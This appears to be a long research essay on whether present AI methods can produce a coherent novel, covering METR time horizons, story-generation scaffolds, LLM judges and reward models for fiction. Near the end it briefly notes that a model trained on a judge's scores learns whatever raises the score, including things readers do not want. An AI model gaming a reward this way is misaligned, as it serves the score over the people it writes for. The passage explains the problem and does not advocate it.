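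This argument counts only the tasks that models have learned to do. In any year, someone could also have listed the tasks that models still couldn't do, and writing a coherent novel would always have been on that list. Patel himself mentions fusion power and flying cars as things that were possible in theory but kept proving too hard. Models have also tended to improve fastest on tasks with answers that a computer can check, and writing a novel isn't one of them.

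### How long a task can a model finish?

The measurements that people cite most often for this view are METR's time horizons. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it would complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR pays professionals to do the tasks, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

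P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's horizon and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. If *b* were 1, a task ten times as long as the horizon would succeed one time in eleven.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) traces the rise from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours".

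Progress has been faster than even specialists who expected it to be fast had predicted. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, now at METR, guessed that the best time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks. In March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

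The recent values are very uncertain, though. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was then using. After METR (2026) enlarged its collection in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. If a model solves most of those, the tasks can't show where its limit is, so the plausible range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. How long the tasks take people is also uncertain. In March METR (2026) suggested that correcting for this might cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but couldn't rule out a cut of 60% or none.

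METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months.

### What carries over to a novel

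Suppose a novel takes six months of full-time work, or about 1,000 hours. That is between four and five doublings from a 40-hour week. If the trend continued at one doubling every 3.6 months, this would take about 17 months and end in the spring of 2028. At the older rate of one every seven months, it would take until the summer of 2029.

Fiction could be much harder for a model than software. METR (2026) has found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. But even a horizon 100 times shorter would add only about two years at the faster rate, and METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields. The rate could also rise. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a METR finding that progress at Anthropic on well-specified tests is roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because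 AI is helping with the research. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check the finding.

The bigger problem is that nobody can say when a model has succeeded at writing a novel. METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's researchers acknowledging that automatic scoring makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements. A novelist makes value judgements on every page. METR also found that models performed substantially worse when it scored their work as a whole instead of with an automatic check.

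The new open-ended tasks support this worry. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed tests of AI systems for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer to writing fiction than fixing code is, because designing a test means inventing something that an informed reader finds worthwhile, and scoring an argument means judging quality without an answer key.

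Months of human work may not be the right measure of how hard a novel is for a model. A novelist's months include typing, which takes a model almost no time. On a set of paid software jobs, OpenAI found that the price of a job, which ought to reflect the hours an engineer needs, didn't predict whether a model would succeed. A novelist halfway through a book also knows it well, while METR's times are closer to how long a new employee would take after just seeing the task.

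Some abilities carry over. A model that can work on a program for the equivalent of a week has to remember its earlier decisions, notice when something has broken and fix it, and a system that revises a novel needs to do the same. But even in software, models do better on benchmarks than in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks) completed 46% of the company's own research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, and 35% of those lasting four to eight. That suggests their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, is a few hours, far short of a week. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between real work and the extrapolations is growing. Still, the two success rates were 23% and 13% in March, so performance on real work is improving quickly too.

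### What counts as more of the same

Scaling alone, starting in 2021, would have meant making GPT-3 larger and training it with more text and computing power. Today's systems also use reinforcement learning, context windows hundreds of times longer than GPT-3's, and scaffolds that let a model use tools and keep notes, all of which were once new research results. So a person who says novels need more than scale and a person who says present methods are enough may agree on every fact, and differ only in whether they count reinforcement learning as an advance or as part of the method.

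The claim that scale alone is enough is therefore different from the claim that improved versions of present methods are enough, and hardly anyone defends the first in its pure form. Branwen comes closest, but even he expects new algorithms. He thinks researchers with plenty of computing power find them by trial and error and later credit insight. He also makes an exception for taste, which matters for fiction. He imagines that taste would be the last human skill AI replaces, so his own last job would be choosing between the essays his AIs bring him.

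Amodei calls his view the "Big Blob of Compute" hypothesis and says that clever new techniques matter very little. The things he says do matter go beyond scale and include the quality and breadth of the data and a training objective that keeps working at larger scales. He counts reinforcement learning as such an objective, so his claim is that improved versions of present methods will be enough. He gives a 90% chance that within ten years AI will amount to a "country of geniuses in a data center". When he explains his remaining doubt, he lists writing a novel among the tasks that are hard to verify, along with planning a mission to Mars and making a discovery like CRISPR.

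Amodei is still almost certain there is a path to tasks that are hard to check, because he already sees skills from checkable tasks spreading to others. Patel objected that if models generalized well, it shouldn't matter so much which tasks are checkable. METR's results on judgement suggest these skills spread less completely than Amodei hopes. He also runs a company that sells these models.

Pachocki describes prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. This view is closer than Amodei's to the idea that scale alone is enough. But OpenAI credits its recent gains in prediction to long-term research as well as computing power, so Pachocki too is defending improved versions of present methods. Patel made the same claim in 2023, when his own estimate was a 70% chance that scaling, better algorithms and better hardware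 would together produce AGI by 2040. Miessler also expects improved versions of present methods to work, with a person supplying the story. Cotra's forecast was about software and does not cover fiction.

Critics are divided in the same way. Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models won't produce human-level AI, and he has started a company to build a different kind of model. Sutskever thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that research matters again, "just with big computers". Both think scale alone is not enough, but LeCun also wants to replace the architecture. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, says existing techniques might reach AGI with some innovation, and sees a roughly 50% chance that one or two big ideas are still missing. All three are talking about general intelligence, which may be more than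 writing a novel requires.

### Slightly short on every page

A sceptic can accept much of this and reply that a book takes hundreds of steps, so small shortfalls at each step add up to a large one. Transformer reports that the best models are getting better at breaking large goals into smaller ones but are often unreliable on long, multi-step tasks. METR's headline numbers can obscure this unreliability because they are based on tasks that a model fails half the time. Witkin notes that the time horizons are much shorter at 80% success.

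Revision can fix many outright mistakes, but scenes that are merely adequate are harder to fix. In the lighthouse story, for example, the swimming lessons might be a little too cheerful, the unread letter might get one mention too few, and the storm might arrive a page too early. An editor checking for contradictions would find none, but by July the reader has half forgotten the letter, and the wreck feels like bad luck.

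Patel's Believer answers that a model can improve with its own feedback as long as it is better at judging work than at producing it, and in 2023 he thought GPT-4 already was. A program that could reliably pick the better of two versions of a scene, taking the rest of the book into account, could improve a novel in hundreds of small steps, and the gains would add up just as the shortfalls do. This approach depends mostly on the model's judgement, which is where METR's latest tests found it weakest.

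## Whether present models can keep a plot consistent over a whole book

Contradictions are the easiest to count of the small flaws that can spoil a long book. Suppose a novel has 100 scenes, and each has a 1% chance of containing a contradiction that nobody corrects. By the same arithmetic as for plot events, the whole book has a 37% chance of containing none. At 0.1% per scene, the chance is 90%.

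The error rate would fall from 1% to 0.1% if the writing model made a tenth as many mistakes, or if a checker caught nine in ten of them. The checker may be much easier to build than a better writing model, since it only has to compare a finished scene with what the book has already established. People who think present methods are enough are largely counting on such checkers.

The calculation assumes errors are independent, but in practice they cluster. If a character's name changes in chapter five and stays changed, every later scene with him is wrong. For the same average number of errors, clustering produces more clean books and more badly broken ones. The calculation also assumes scene 90 is no riskier than scene 10, although scene 90 has far more earlier facts to contradict.

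It also assumes a reliable checker. A model that checks its own writing may miss the same kinds of errors it tends to make, and running the check twice would help little. False alarms can also add errors by triggering unnecessary rewrites. Suppose the checker catches nine in ten real errors but also flags a quarter of the clean scenes, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of introducing a new contradiction. The program then makes about 25 unnecessary rewrites, and the chance of a clean book drops from 90% to about 70%.

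### Writing enough words

A model has to be able to write a whole novel before it can keep the plot consistent, and models that write in a single pass tend to stop early. In *On Stable Long-Form Generation* (May 2026), He, Yang and colleagues gave models the same instructions five times each and measured how much the length varied. Asked for a story in 100 sections, GPT-4o mini wrote an average of seven sections and 959 words, less than 5% of the target length. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sections every time, averaging 176 words. The researchers also found a partial remedy that needs no retraining. By making the model less likely to choose tokens associated with known failures, they increased one model's average output by 148% and reduced the variation by 69%.

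Those models date from 2024. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, September 2026) tested two much newer models on 10,000-word stories, accepting anything within 20% of that length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met the length requirement on 21% of first attempts and GPT-5.6 Luna on 74%.

A scaffold largely overcomes the length problem by asking the model for one chapter at a time. Wan and Chen's software counts the words in each chapter and has the model rewrite any that miss their target length by more than 20%. With a target of 100,000 words, their stories averaged 108,295 words on DeepSeek and 94,798 on GPT-5.6 Luna.

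### Outlines

A program that writes chapter by chapter needs some way to make the chapters belong to the same book, and the usual method is to write an outline first. Re3, a 2022 system by Kevin Yang and colleagues, worked like this:

1. GPT-3 expanded a premise into a setting, a list of characters and a short outline.
2. For each new passage, the software assembled a fresh prompt from the relevant part of the outline, the character descriptions, a summary of earlier events and the most recent text.
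3. GPT-3 wrote several versions of the passage, and other models ranked them by how well they followed from the story so far and how closely they kept to the outline.
4. An editing step looked for contradictions in the facts about each character and tried to correct them.

Re3's stories were a couple of thousand words long. DOC, which the same group released later in 2022, moved more of the work into planning. It divided each point of the outline into smaller points, each with its own setting and characters, and steered the model's choice of words towards the current point. Human readers judged its plots more coherent than Re3's. DOC shows that a program can make a plan with several levels, but not that it can revise one halfway through a book. Some people consider this kind of hierarchical planning unsolved, and revision is the harder part of it.

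A fixed outline can't cover details that a model invents as it writes, so more recent systems record those details as they arise.

### Keeping a record of the story

Wan and Chen's Narrative State Tracking Agent also starts with an outline, which has 40 chapters for a 100,000-word book. The outline doesn't change once writing begins. Before each chapter, the model receives the original prompt, the whole outline and a narrative state, but none of the earlier prose. To check something, it can reread up to three chapters and run up to five searches of the text.

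The state has three parts. The first describes each main character's location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and condition, and each new description replaces the old one. The second lists past events that the outline doesn't mention but that may matter later. The third lists requirements for later chapters, such as using a planted clue or staging a promised confrontation, and the model removes each one when the story meets it. In the lighthouse story, the state after April would record that Ines has a letter she hasn't read and that the letter still has to matter. The model updates all three parts once per chapter, after finishing it. For one story of 110,700 words, the final state was about 18,500 words long and held 17 characters, 153 past events and six open requirements.

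Wan and Chen compared this with a rolling summary, a free-text account of the story so far that the model rewrites after every chapter. Both methods used the same outlines. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then looked for contradictions and quoted the conflicting passages. The table gives the number of contradictions it reported per 10,000 words, averaged over 100 stories at each length up to 50,000 words and 50 stories at 100,000 words.

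| Model and method | 10,000 words | 20,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rolling summary | 9.2 | 10.9 | 11.5 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, narrative state | 6.4 | 8.4 | 8.9 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, rolling summary | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, narrative state | 6.8 | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.2 |

At 100,000 words, the narrative state reduced reported contradictions by 39% on DeepSeek and 23% on GPT-5.6 Luna, and the error rate was little higher than at 10,000 words. It required no retraining, and generating a story of this length on DeepSeek cost about $1.32. The state also brought DeepSeek level with GPT-5.6 Luna, which Wan and Chen regard as the stronger model. This is some evidence that engineering can substitute for a better model, although the judge is from the same model family as DeepSeek and may favour its writing.

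The summaries failed mainly because the model kept paraphrasing them. In a horror story about a videotape that affects only people born after a certain date, one character says she was born in 1961. The summary later gives her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end, the book gives her birth date as 6 February 1963. The judge reported 25 contradictions in the last four chapters of that story and 10 in the version with a narrative state.

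But the state also preserves mistakes. In another story, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter and is called Bishop Haldane a few chapters later. The model recorded the new name, and later chapters used it. The software has a tool for correcting earlier text, but the models used it between 0.1 and 2.3 times per story on average. Nothing compares new entries with earlier chapters, a check Wan and Chen suggest adding. So this system mostly lacks the checker from the worked example, and its gains come from giving the writer better notes.

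The stories still contain many contradictions. If the rest of a 100,000-word book resembled the part that the judge checked, 7.2 contradictions per 10,000 words would mean 72 in the book. The true number is probably much lower because the judge often counts one error several times. When Wan and Chen planted obvious contradictions, it reported each one under about four headings. Dividing 72 by four gives 18, which is still 18 times the rate of one error per 100 scenes. At that rate, a book without contradictions would be almost impossible. But Wan and Chen didn't run the judge on any published novels, so nobody knows how many contradictions it would report in a carefully edited novel by a human.

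In a separate test on 20,000-word stories, Wan and Chen removed parts of the system. The rate rose from 8.4 to 9.4 without the state, and to 9.8 when the model kept the state but could no longer reread, search or correct earlier chapters. Notes and access to the original text both helped.

### Dropped threads and causal links

The judge sorts errors into 19 types. Most concern facts, such as names, ages, appearances and distances. Three are closer to plot coherence: events without a cause, faulty causal logic, and abandoned plot threads. At 100,000 words, the narrative state cut errors of causal logic by about half on DeepSeek and about two-fifths on GPT-5.6 Luna.

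The state did less to reduce abandoned threads. On GPT-5.6 Luna, the rate was 1.94 with a rolling summary and 1.90 with the state. Unlike most other errors, these are judged across the entire story, so the figures mean roughly two abandoned threads per book. The state is supposed to prevent this, but when the 100,000-word stories ended, it still listed about nine open requirements on average for each model. Some may be loose ends that suit the story, and the model may have resolved others without updating the list. A rule that the closing chapters must deal with the list would be easy to add, so this weakness doesn't look like one that needs a breakthrough.

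A story can also get a low score without having a plot. In the first version of the lighthouse story, the judge might flag the unread letter as an abandoned thread, but none of its categories covers events that could change places. Wan and Chen had the same judge rate general writing quality on a ten-point scale. The scores for long stories were all between about 9.0 and 9.2, whichever method produced them, so they don't help much in judging plots.

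### Finding the right fact

A stored fact helps only if the program can find it when it matters. In *Narrative World Model*, Saifullah, Kornmaier and colleagues (2026) built a memory system for long fiction and tested it by asking questions about existing books. They work for Pocket FM, which produces serialized audio fiction.

When an author finishes a chapter, a language model extracts records from it. The records cover the usual facts about people, places and objects, and also some that matter specifically to fiction:

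- what each character knows and doesn't know;
- when an event happened and when the reader learned of it;
- whether a set-up has paid off yet.

Each record includes the passage that supports it, and each link between records applies to a set range of chapters. If a character hides a key in chapter four and nobody mentions it until chapter thirty, the memory can still give its last known location. To answer a question, the software searches for relevant records, follows their links to related ones, and passes a small selection to a model that writes the answer. It never uses chapters after the point in the book that the question is about.

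The main test used 176 questions about five private serials of 50 chapters each, and every question required evidence from at least two chapters. With the Narrative World Model, 89.8% of answers were correct, compared with 57.4% with Graphiti, a general-purpose memory system for AI agents. On 576 questions about 12 public-domain books, the figures were 62.5% and 51.6%. The difference was much smaller on the books that outsiders can check, and even the better system failed on more than a third of those questions.

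Accuracy depended mostly on retrieval. When Saifullah and colleagues gave the answering model as many of the stored records as would fit, without searching for relevant ones, accuracy on the private questions fell to 35.8%. When they gave it the correct chapters of the book, it answered all 176 correctly. The model could evidently understand what it read, and it failed because it didn't have the right passage. Giving it all the earlier chapters, about 80,000 tokens, did no better than the small selection, which suggests that a larger context window alone would not solve the problem.

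These results show that ordinary software can do a good part of tracking what characters know, at least for questions about who knows a secret and when they learned it. The student's essay says such tracking probably needs a change in a model's design, and that may still be true for the harder case of what one character thinks another believes. The researchers also leave writing to future work, so they haven't shown that a novelist program with this memory would use it well. The test supplied the questions, but a program writing a novel would have to recognize that a fact might matter before it could look it up.

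### Plots without a fixed outline

A program can also work out the plot as it goes, by giving each character a separate agent and letting the characters act. This should reduce the old problem of characters who all seem to be working towards the author's ending. *Magnet*, another Pocket FM system from July 2026, takes this approach. *From Personas to Plot* (Ho, Aluru and colleagues, 2026) starts with descriptions of the characters and a general goal for the story. At each step, every character agent proposes an action. A different model acts as a critic and rejects actions that are vague, repetitive, implausible or out of character. Claude Opus 4.7 then chooses among the remaining actions and writes the next paragraph.

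Magnet's narrative state is a list of named values. For example, the entry for holding back evidence is true while Lucia is hiding a letter and becomes false when she reveals it. The software changes the list only after the narrator has used an action, so rejected ideas don't become facts.

Ho and colleagues used Magnet, a multi-agent system, to generate five stories of about 20 pages (10,000 to 15,000 words) and five of about 100 pages (50,000 to 60,000 words). They compared these with stories from Opus 4.7 working alone and from two other multi-agent systems, StoryBox and StoryWriter. Two smaller models, acting as editors, listed problems in each story as a whole, in five random sections and in five random sentences. At 100 pages, they listed an average of 86 problems for Magnet, 105 for StoryBox, 106 for StoryWriter and 201 for Opus alone. They also scored the stories out of 100, with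 averages of 79.6 for Magnet and 71.0 for Opus alone.

Removing one component at a time from the 20-page version raised the number of problems from 84 to 109 without the critic, to 117 without the state, and to 120 without goals that change. Most of the increase came from the sampled sections rather than the stories as a whole.

The marks for whole stories are the most relevant to a novel, because they cover logical consistency, themes and whether the characters' development is complete. Magnet scored 86.2 at 20 pages and 80.0 at 100, slightly below the 87.1 and 81.5 that Opus scored alone. These differences are too small to be meaningful with five stories at each length, but the scores provide no evidence that what Magnet adds to Opus improved the overall story. The comparison with StoryBox and StoryWriter is hard to interpret because those systems wrote their prose with GPT-5.4, while Magnet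 used Opus.

Magnet's way of choosing goals is a more basic problem. The characters began to repeat themselves after about 15 steps, so the software replaces any goal they haven't reached by then. The goals also became repetitive after about 40 steps, so every 40 steps the software moves the story to a new kind of conflict, for example from trouble at work to trouble in the family. This keeps things happening, but the conflict changes on a fixed schedule rather than as a result of earlier events. The result may suit a long-running serial better than a novel.

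*CreAgentive* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) works on a much larger scale and comes closer to planning a plot. It stores the story as two linked graphs. One holds the characters and their changing relationships, and the other holds events and scenes, along with each event's consequences and its emotional effect on everyone involved.

For each chapter, the software proposes several short-term goals. Character agents take turns building a sequence of events towards each goal, and each agent has only the information its character could know. A scoring model picks the best sequence, and the software adds it to the graphs. This continues until the story reaches its long-term goal. The software then writes the prose, using a recall agent to find relevant events from earlier chapters and a thread agent to check the plans for later ones. When it writes a dinner party, it can therefore prepare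 for the later revelation that one of the guests is the killer. Elkins thought a model writing in one pass couldn't manage this kind of preparation.

CreAgentive, a system by Cheng and colleagues, produced a story of 2,770 chapters, which is about 1.8 million or 12 million words, depending on which of two reported chapter lengths applies. On a ten-point scale that combines seven qualities, five human raters gave the story 8.28 and an automatic judge gave it 8.17. *Worm*, a very long web serial by a human author, scored 8.71 with the human raters and 8.37 with the automatic judge. Removing the recall and thread agents lowered the coherence score from 8.6 to 7.5, the largest effect of any component.

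CreAgentive's coherence score also stayed close to 8.0 from chapter 10 to chapter 2,700, which Cheng and colleagues take as evidence of stable quality. But the automatic judge assesses the overall story from short summaries of the chapters. If a character has a scar in chapter 12 but not in chapter 900, and neither summary includes the scar, the judge can't detect the inconsistency. A steady score from such a judge may show only that the summaries stay equally coherent.

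### How far to trust the judges

All of these results depend heavily on language models as judges. Wan and Chen tested their judge most thoroughly. They inserted 120 pairs of contradictory statements into stories, some of them about 100,000 words apart, and the judge found 119 and correctly identified the kind of error in each. A weaker judge caught 93% of the contradictions in stories of 10,000 and 20,000 words but only 53% in those of 50,000 and 100,000. However, the inserted contradictions were obvious. A contradiction that depends on an inference, such as a character acting on something he shouldn't know yet, is much harder to spot.

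The judge also reported a contradiction of the expected type in roughly 25% of the 24 control pairs, which didn't contain one. With so few pairs, the false alarm rate is uncertain. A judge like this is useful for comparing two methods, because its false alarms affect both. It would cause problems as an automatic editor, since false alarms in a quarter of clean scenes undid much of the benefit in the worked example.

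Judges also have trouble with long stories. In an earlier trial, Wan and Chen had a judge list every contradiction in whole stories. It found an average of 3.7 in stories of 20,000 words and 9.3 in stories of 100,000 words. The longer stories seemed to have fewer errors per page, probably because the judge missed more of them. For this reason, their main results mostly cover errors in about the last 10,000 words of each story, although the judge could use all the earlier text as evidence.

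Scores for coherence are less reliable than counts of contradictions. Cheng and colleagues gave the stories from each system to five judge models. For a story by an updated version of DOC, the judges' coherence scores ranged from 4.2 to 7.0, while human raters gave it 7.5. Human scores have problems too, because the same score is a smaller achievement for a short story, which has much less to keep consistent. Raters gave 9.1 for coherence to a five-chapter story from a system called Agents' Room, and 8.7 to the much longer *Worm*.

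The researchers report very little human reading of long outputs, and none of them report that anyone read a novel-length output from beginning to end. Wan and Chen used no human evaluation and say that their conclusions are about the metrics, not what readers experience. Ho and colleagues checked a sample of 320 problems listed by their automatic editors and agreed with 268 of them. They read only the relevant part of the story each time, so the check shows that most of the reported problems were real but doesn't show how many the editors missed. Cheng and colleagues don't say how much of the 2,770 chapters their five raters read. Reading all of them at 250 words a minute would take each rater about 117 hours, even using the lower estimate of the story's length.

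Together, the experiments support the view that better engineering can reduce contradictions over a novel without retraining the model or changing its architecture. Retraining might help further. Wan and Chen trained a small model to use their system and cut its reported contradictions by about a fifth, though only in 10,000-word stories. The evidence about plot coherence is much weaker. The systems keep track of causes and promises, but the most direct comparison of whole stories, in Magnet, found no improvement over a single model. These results leave open whether present methods can keep a plot coherent over a whole novel.

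### A test that would decide it

In the most useful experiment, a program would turn each of 30 short premises into a 100,000-word novel, with nobody choosing between drafts. The organizers would add 30 ordinary published novels of similar length, recent enough that the models hadn't trained on them. Two copy editors would read every book in full without knowing who or what wrote it, and list each contradiction and abandoned thread. The organizers would also plant a few errors in every book and use the share the editors caught to estimate how many real errors they had missed.

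To test the plot, the editors would apply the deletion test to 20 events from different parts of each book and list the earlier events that the ending depends on. If the machine novels did about as well as the published ones on both tests, present methods would be enough for a coherent plot, whatever critics thought of the prose. If the machine novels had few contradictions but their events were easy to delete, the gains so far would be in consistency alone.

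The organizers could separate the effects of scale and engineering by producing the machine novels in three ways: with the newest model and only an outline, with the same model and a full scaffold, and with an older model and the same scaffold. If the older model with the scaffold beat the newer one without it, the engineering would matter more than the model. A large gap between the two models with the same scaffold would be evidence that scale matters. If every version fell far short and the two models differed little, there would be much better evidence than there is now that a breakthrough is needed.

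Generating the 90 machine novels would cost about $120 at Wan and Chen's prices. Reading all 120 books twice would take 3,600 hours, at 15 hours per careful reading, which is probably why researchers keep using language models to do the reading.

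## Whether models can be trained to write fiction that readers value

A company that wants to train a model to write novels has the same reading problem on a larger scale, because it needs verdicts on thousands of drafts. Some people think this is the main obstacle, and that a model of the present size and design could learn to write good fiction if developers had a reliable reward signal. If they are right, a cheap way of judging novels would help more than larger models or new architectures.

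### No answer key

In mathematics and programming, a few lines of software can score a model's answers. *Writing-Zero* (2025) gives the usual rule, in which the reward is 1 if the model's answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 if it isn't. For code, the software runs a set of tests. Checking an answer takes almost no computation, so the model can make as many attempts as the developers' computers allow. The rule is also hard to cheat, since a long and confident wrong answer still scores −1.

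Some aspects of a novel can be checked almost objectively. Software can count the words and search for contradictions. *RLMR* (2025) uses this kind of check alongside a score for quality. One model turns the user's request into a checklist and passes the text only if it meets every item. Such a checklist can cover whether Ines's letter matters later in the plot, but not whether the reader cares.

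For everything else, developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two texts people will prefer. The one in *RLMR* learned from 200,000 samples, each with a prompt and two responses, of which a person had picked the better. The standard version gives every text a score *r* and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two texts with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the choices people made. The writing model is then trained to get high scores, without any readers involved, so what it learns depends on the texts the original raters read when they chose.

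### What people reward in 550 words

Readers in this research have usually judged short pieces. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) used stories from a Reddit forum where people write in response to prompts and vote for the stories they like. It paired the stories and treated the one with more votes as better, which gave 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing. The test stories averaged 550 words. The best trained reward models agreed with the voters on 78% of the test pairs, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best judge without this training.

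The votes reflected length as well as quality. In Fein and colleagues' original data, the longer story won 65% of the time, and a reward model trained on that data scored the longer story higher in most cases. They then removed pairs until short and long stories won equally often, but developers can't correct for biases they haven't noticed.

The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that the winners often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or some wordplay. Many of the losers were dry or confusing, but incoherence didn't generally distinguish them from the winners. A model trained on these votes would learn to be funny and surprising for two pages, but it would learn very little about plot coherence, because coherence rarely decided the vote at that length.

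*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which a judge has to pick the preferred story out of four. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time. GPT-4o, the best existing judge, was right on 66.3% of 1,133 sets of stories. Several reward models did worse than guessing, and one got only 14.9%, which suggests it consistently favoured the wrong stories. Existing reward models also tended to score machine-written stories above human ones, so training a model to maximise those scores could move its writing further from human fiction.

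Better data helped a great deal. Xia and colleagues built about 100,000 pairs, many of them from human stories. In some pairs, a language model had rewritten only the ending, and the original counted as the better version. A fairly small reward model trained on these pairs reached 75.0%. On the sets where coherence mattered most, it scored 77.5%, compared with 63.4% for GPT-4o. However, four language models had ranked most of the test stories before people checked the rankings, so the 75.0% partly measures agreement with those models.

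Reward models that explain their judgments may not be more accurate. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026) objects that most reward models can't explain why one story is better, and proposes one that produces written explanations. But when Fein and colleagues had their judge models reason before choosing, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%.

An imperfect judge can still be useful. Suppose a program writes two versions of each of 100 scenes and keeps the one a judge prefers. A judge that is right 78% of the time would keep the better version in about 78 scenes, compared with about 50 for a coin toss. Bias does more harm than random error because it pushes every scene in the same direction. If the judge slightly prefers scenes that spell out what the characters feel, the finished book will do so too often. Training on the judge's scores makes this worse, because the model learns to do whatever raises its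 score, including things readers don't want.

### Rating whole books

Developers could avoid some of these problems by asking people to compare complete novels. At 250 words a minute, reading every training pair in *LitBench* would take roughly 3,200 hours if those stories were also about 550 words long. With 100,000-word novels, the same number of pairs would take about 584,000 hours, or a year's work for about 290 full-time readers. Paying them $15 an hour would cost almost $9 million. A university couldn't easily pay this, but a large AI company could, so money alone doesn't explain why such ratings are scarce.

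Reading time is a bigger problem. The model changes as it trains, so developers need ratings of its new work. A team could rate a batch of short stories in an afternoon, but a batch of novels would take days or weeks, and training might need many batches.

Each verdict also carries very little information. A choice between two books provides at most one bit, while the books together contain about 266,000 tokens. If a reader prefers one book for its ending, training will also reward its dull sixth chapter. Training on long programs that only pass or fail their tests has the same problem, but developers can compensate with an enormous number of attempts. Readers could mark the passages that worked, as an editor does, but this would take even longer. Rating short pieces is much more practical, provided that skill at them carries over to books.

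### Good sentences, muddled chapters

If the reward signal is what matters, writing should have improved more slowly than coding and mathematics. Nathan Lambert, who has just finished a textbook on training models with human feedback, thinks it has. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, he says that models have made surprisingly little progress at long non-fiction. Some of the models best known for their writing, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.5, are now fairly old, while coding and mathematics have gone from passable to superhuman in about the same period. He says that writing well "feels orthogonal" to most of the skills that are improving, so getting better at them does little for a model's writing. He thinks writing is a hard skill with little good training data, and that companies haven't simply ignored it.

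The models Lambert uses are good at small units of text. GPT-5.5 Pro found minor errors throughout a manuscript of 200 to 300 pages. But when he asks for a whole chapter, the result is muddled and contains random conceptual mistakes, because the models are bad at going back over the parts and fitting them together. Errors used to build up in the same way in mathematics and code, and he credits training on checkable answers with reducing them. He estimates that AI saves 10–20% of the effort of writing such a book, and he expects that people will still do much of the work on the best textbooks in two to five years.

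If Lambert is right, METR's time horizons can't be extrapolated to novels, even with a generous allowance for fiction being harder, because another doubling of the time horizon for software tasks would bring a novel no closer. But his evidence is one expert's experience with a textbook, which has to be accurate about its subject in a way a novel doesn't. He expects AI to master long non-fiction before creative writing, so his timescale gives little reason to expect a good AI novel soon.

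Lambert also thinks people get poor writing partly because they ask for it carelessly. He asked Claude Fable 5 for a great poem about a goldfish, and by its own later account it made only a minimal plan before writing the poem straight out. A model's account of its own process isn't very reliable, but his advice is sensible enough. He recommends detailed prompts, much more work before the final answer, and other models as judges. He expects this kind of engineering to improve the writing but not transform it.

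### Writing down good taste

The writer Jasmine Sun is more optimistic about scoring. In *why LLMs are bad writers but good editors* (2026), she gives three reasons from her March 2026 article in The Atlantic for why AI prose has lagged: good writing is hard to evaluate, it needs grounding in real-life experience, and it isn't a business priority, so other training goals get in the way.

She came to think that evaluation might be the easiest of these to fix, because current methods are so crude. One person who evaluated writing for the company Scale AI had to count exclamation marks as a measure of tone and grade fan fiction on its "factuality". A company could hire better judges. Sun describes a study by the computer scientist Tuhin Chakrabarty, in which literary agents, professors and graduate writing students drew up 14 criteria for a short story of the kind The New Yorker publishes. One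 criterion is whether the story has turns that are both surprising and appropriate, which is close to what Elkins calls narrative causation. Experts who applied the criteria without knowing who had written the stories largely agreed with one another and scored the AI stories below the human ones.

Sun also says that language models can already evaluate stories. She has given Claude a set of criteria based on her own taste, and finds it as good an editor as many people she has worked with. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Xia and colleagues, in which the best existing judge was wrong a third of the time. But training needs a more reliable judge than editing does, because a writer can ignore a bad suggestion, while training pushes a model toward whatever the judge scores highly.

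Sun's other two reasons are that companies have trained models for other things at the expense of writing, and that models lack experience. If the first is right, companies could change their priorities without any breakthrough. Lack of experience would be harder to overcome, but her argument for it is mainly about non-fiction, where the writer has to go out and talk to people.

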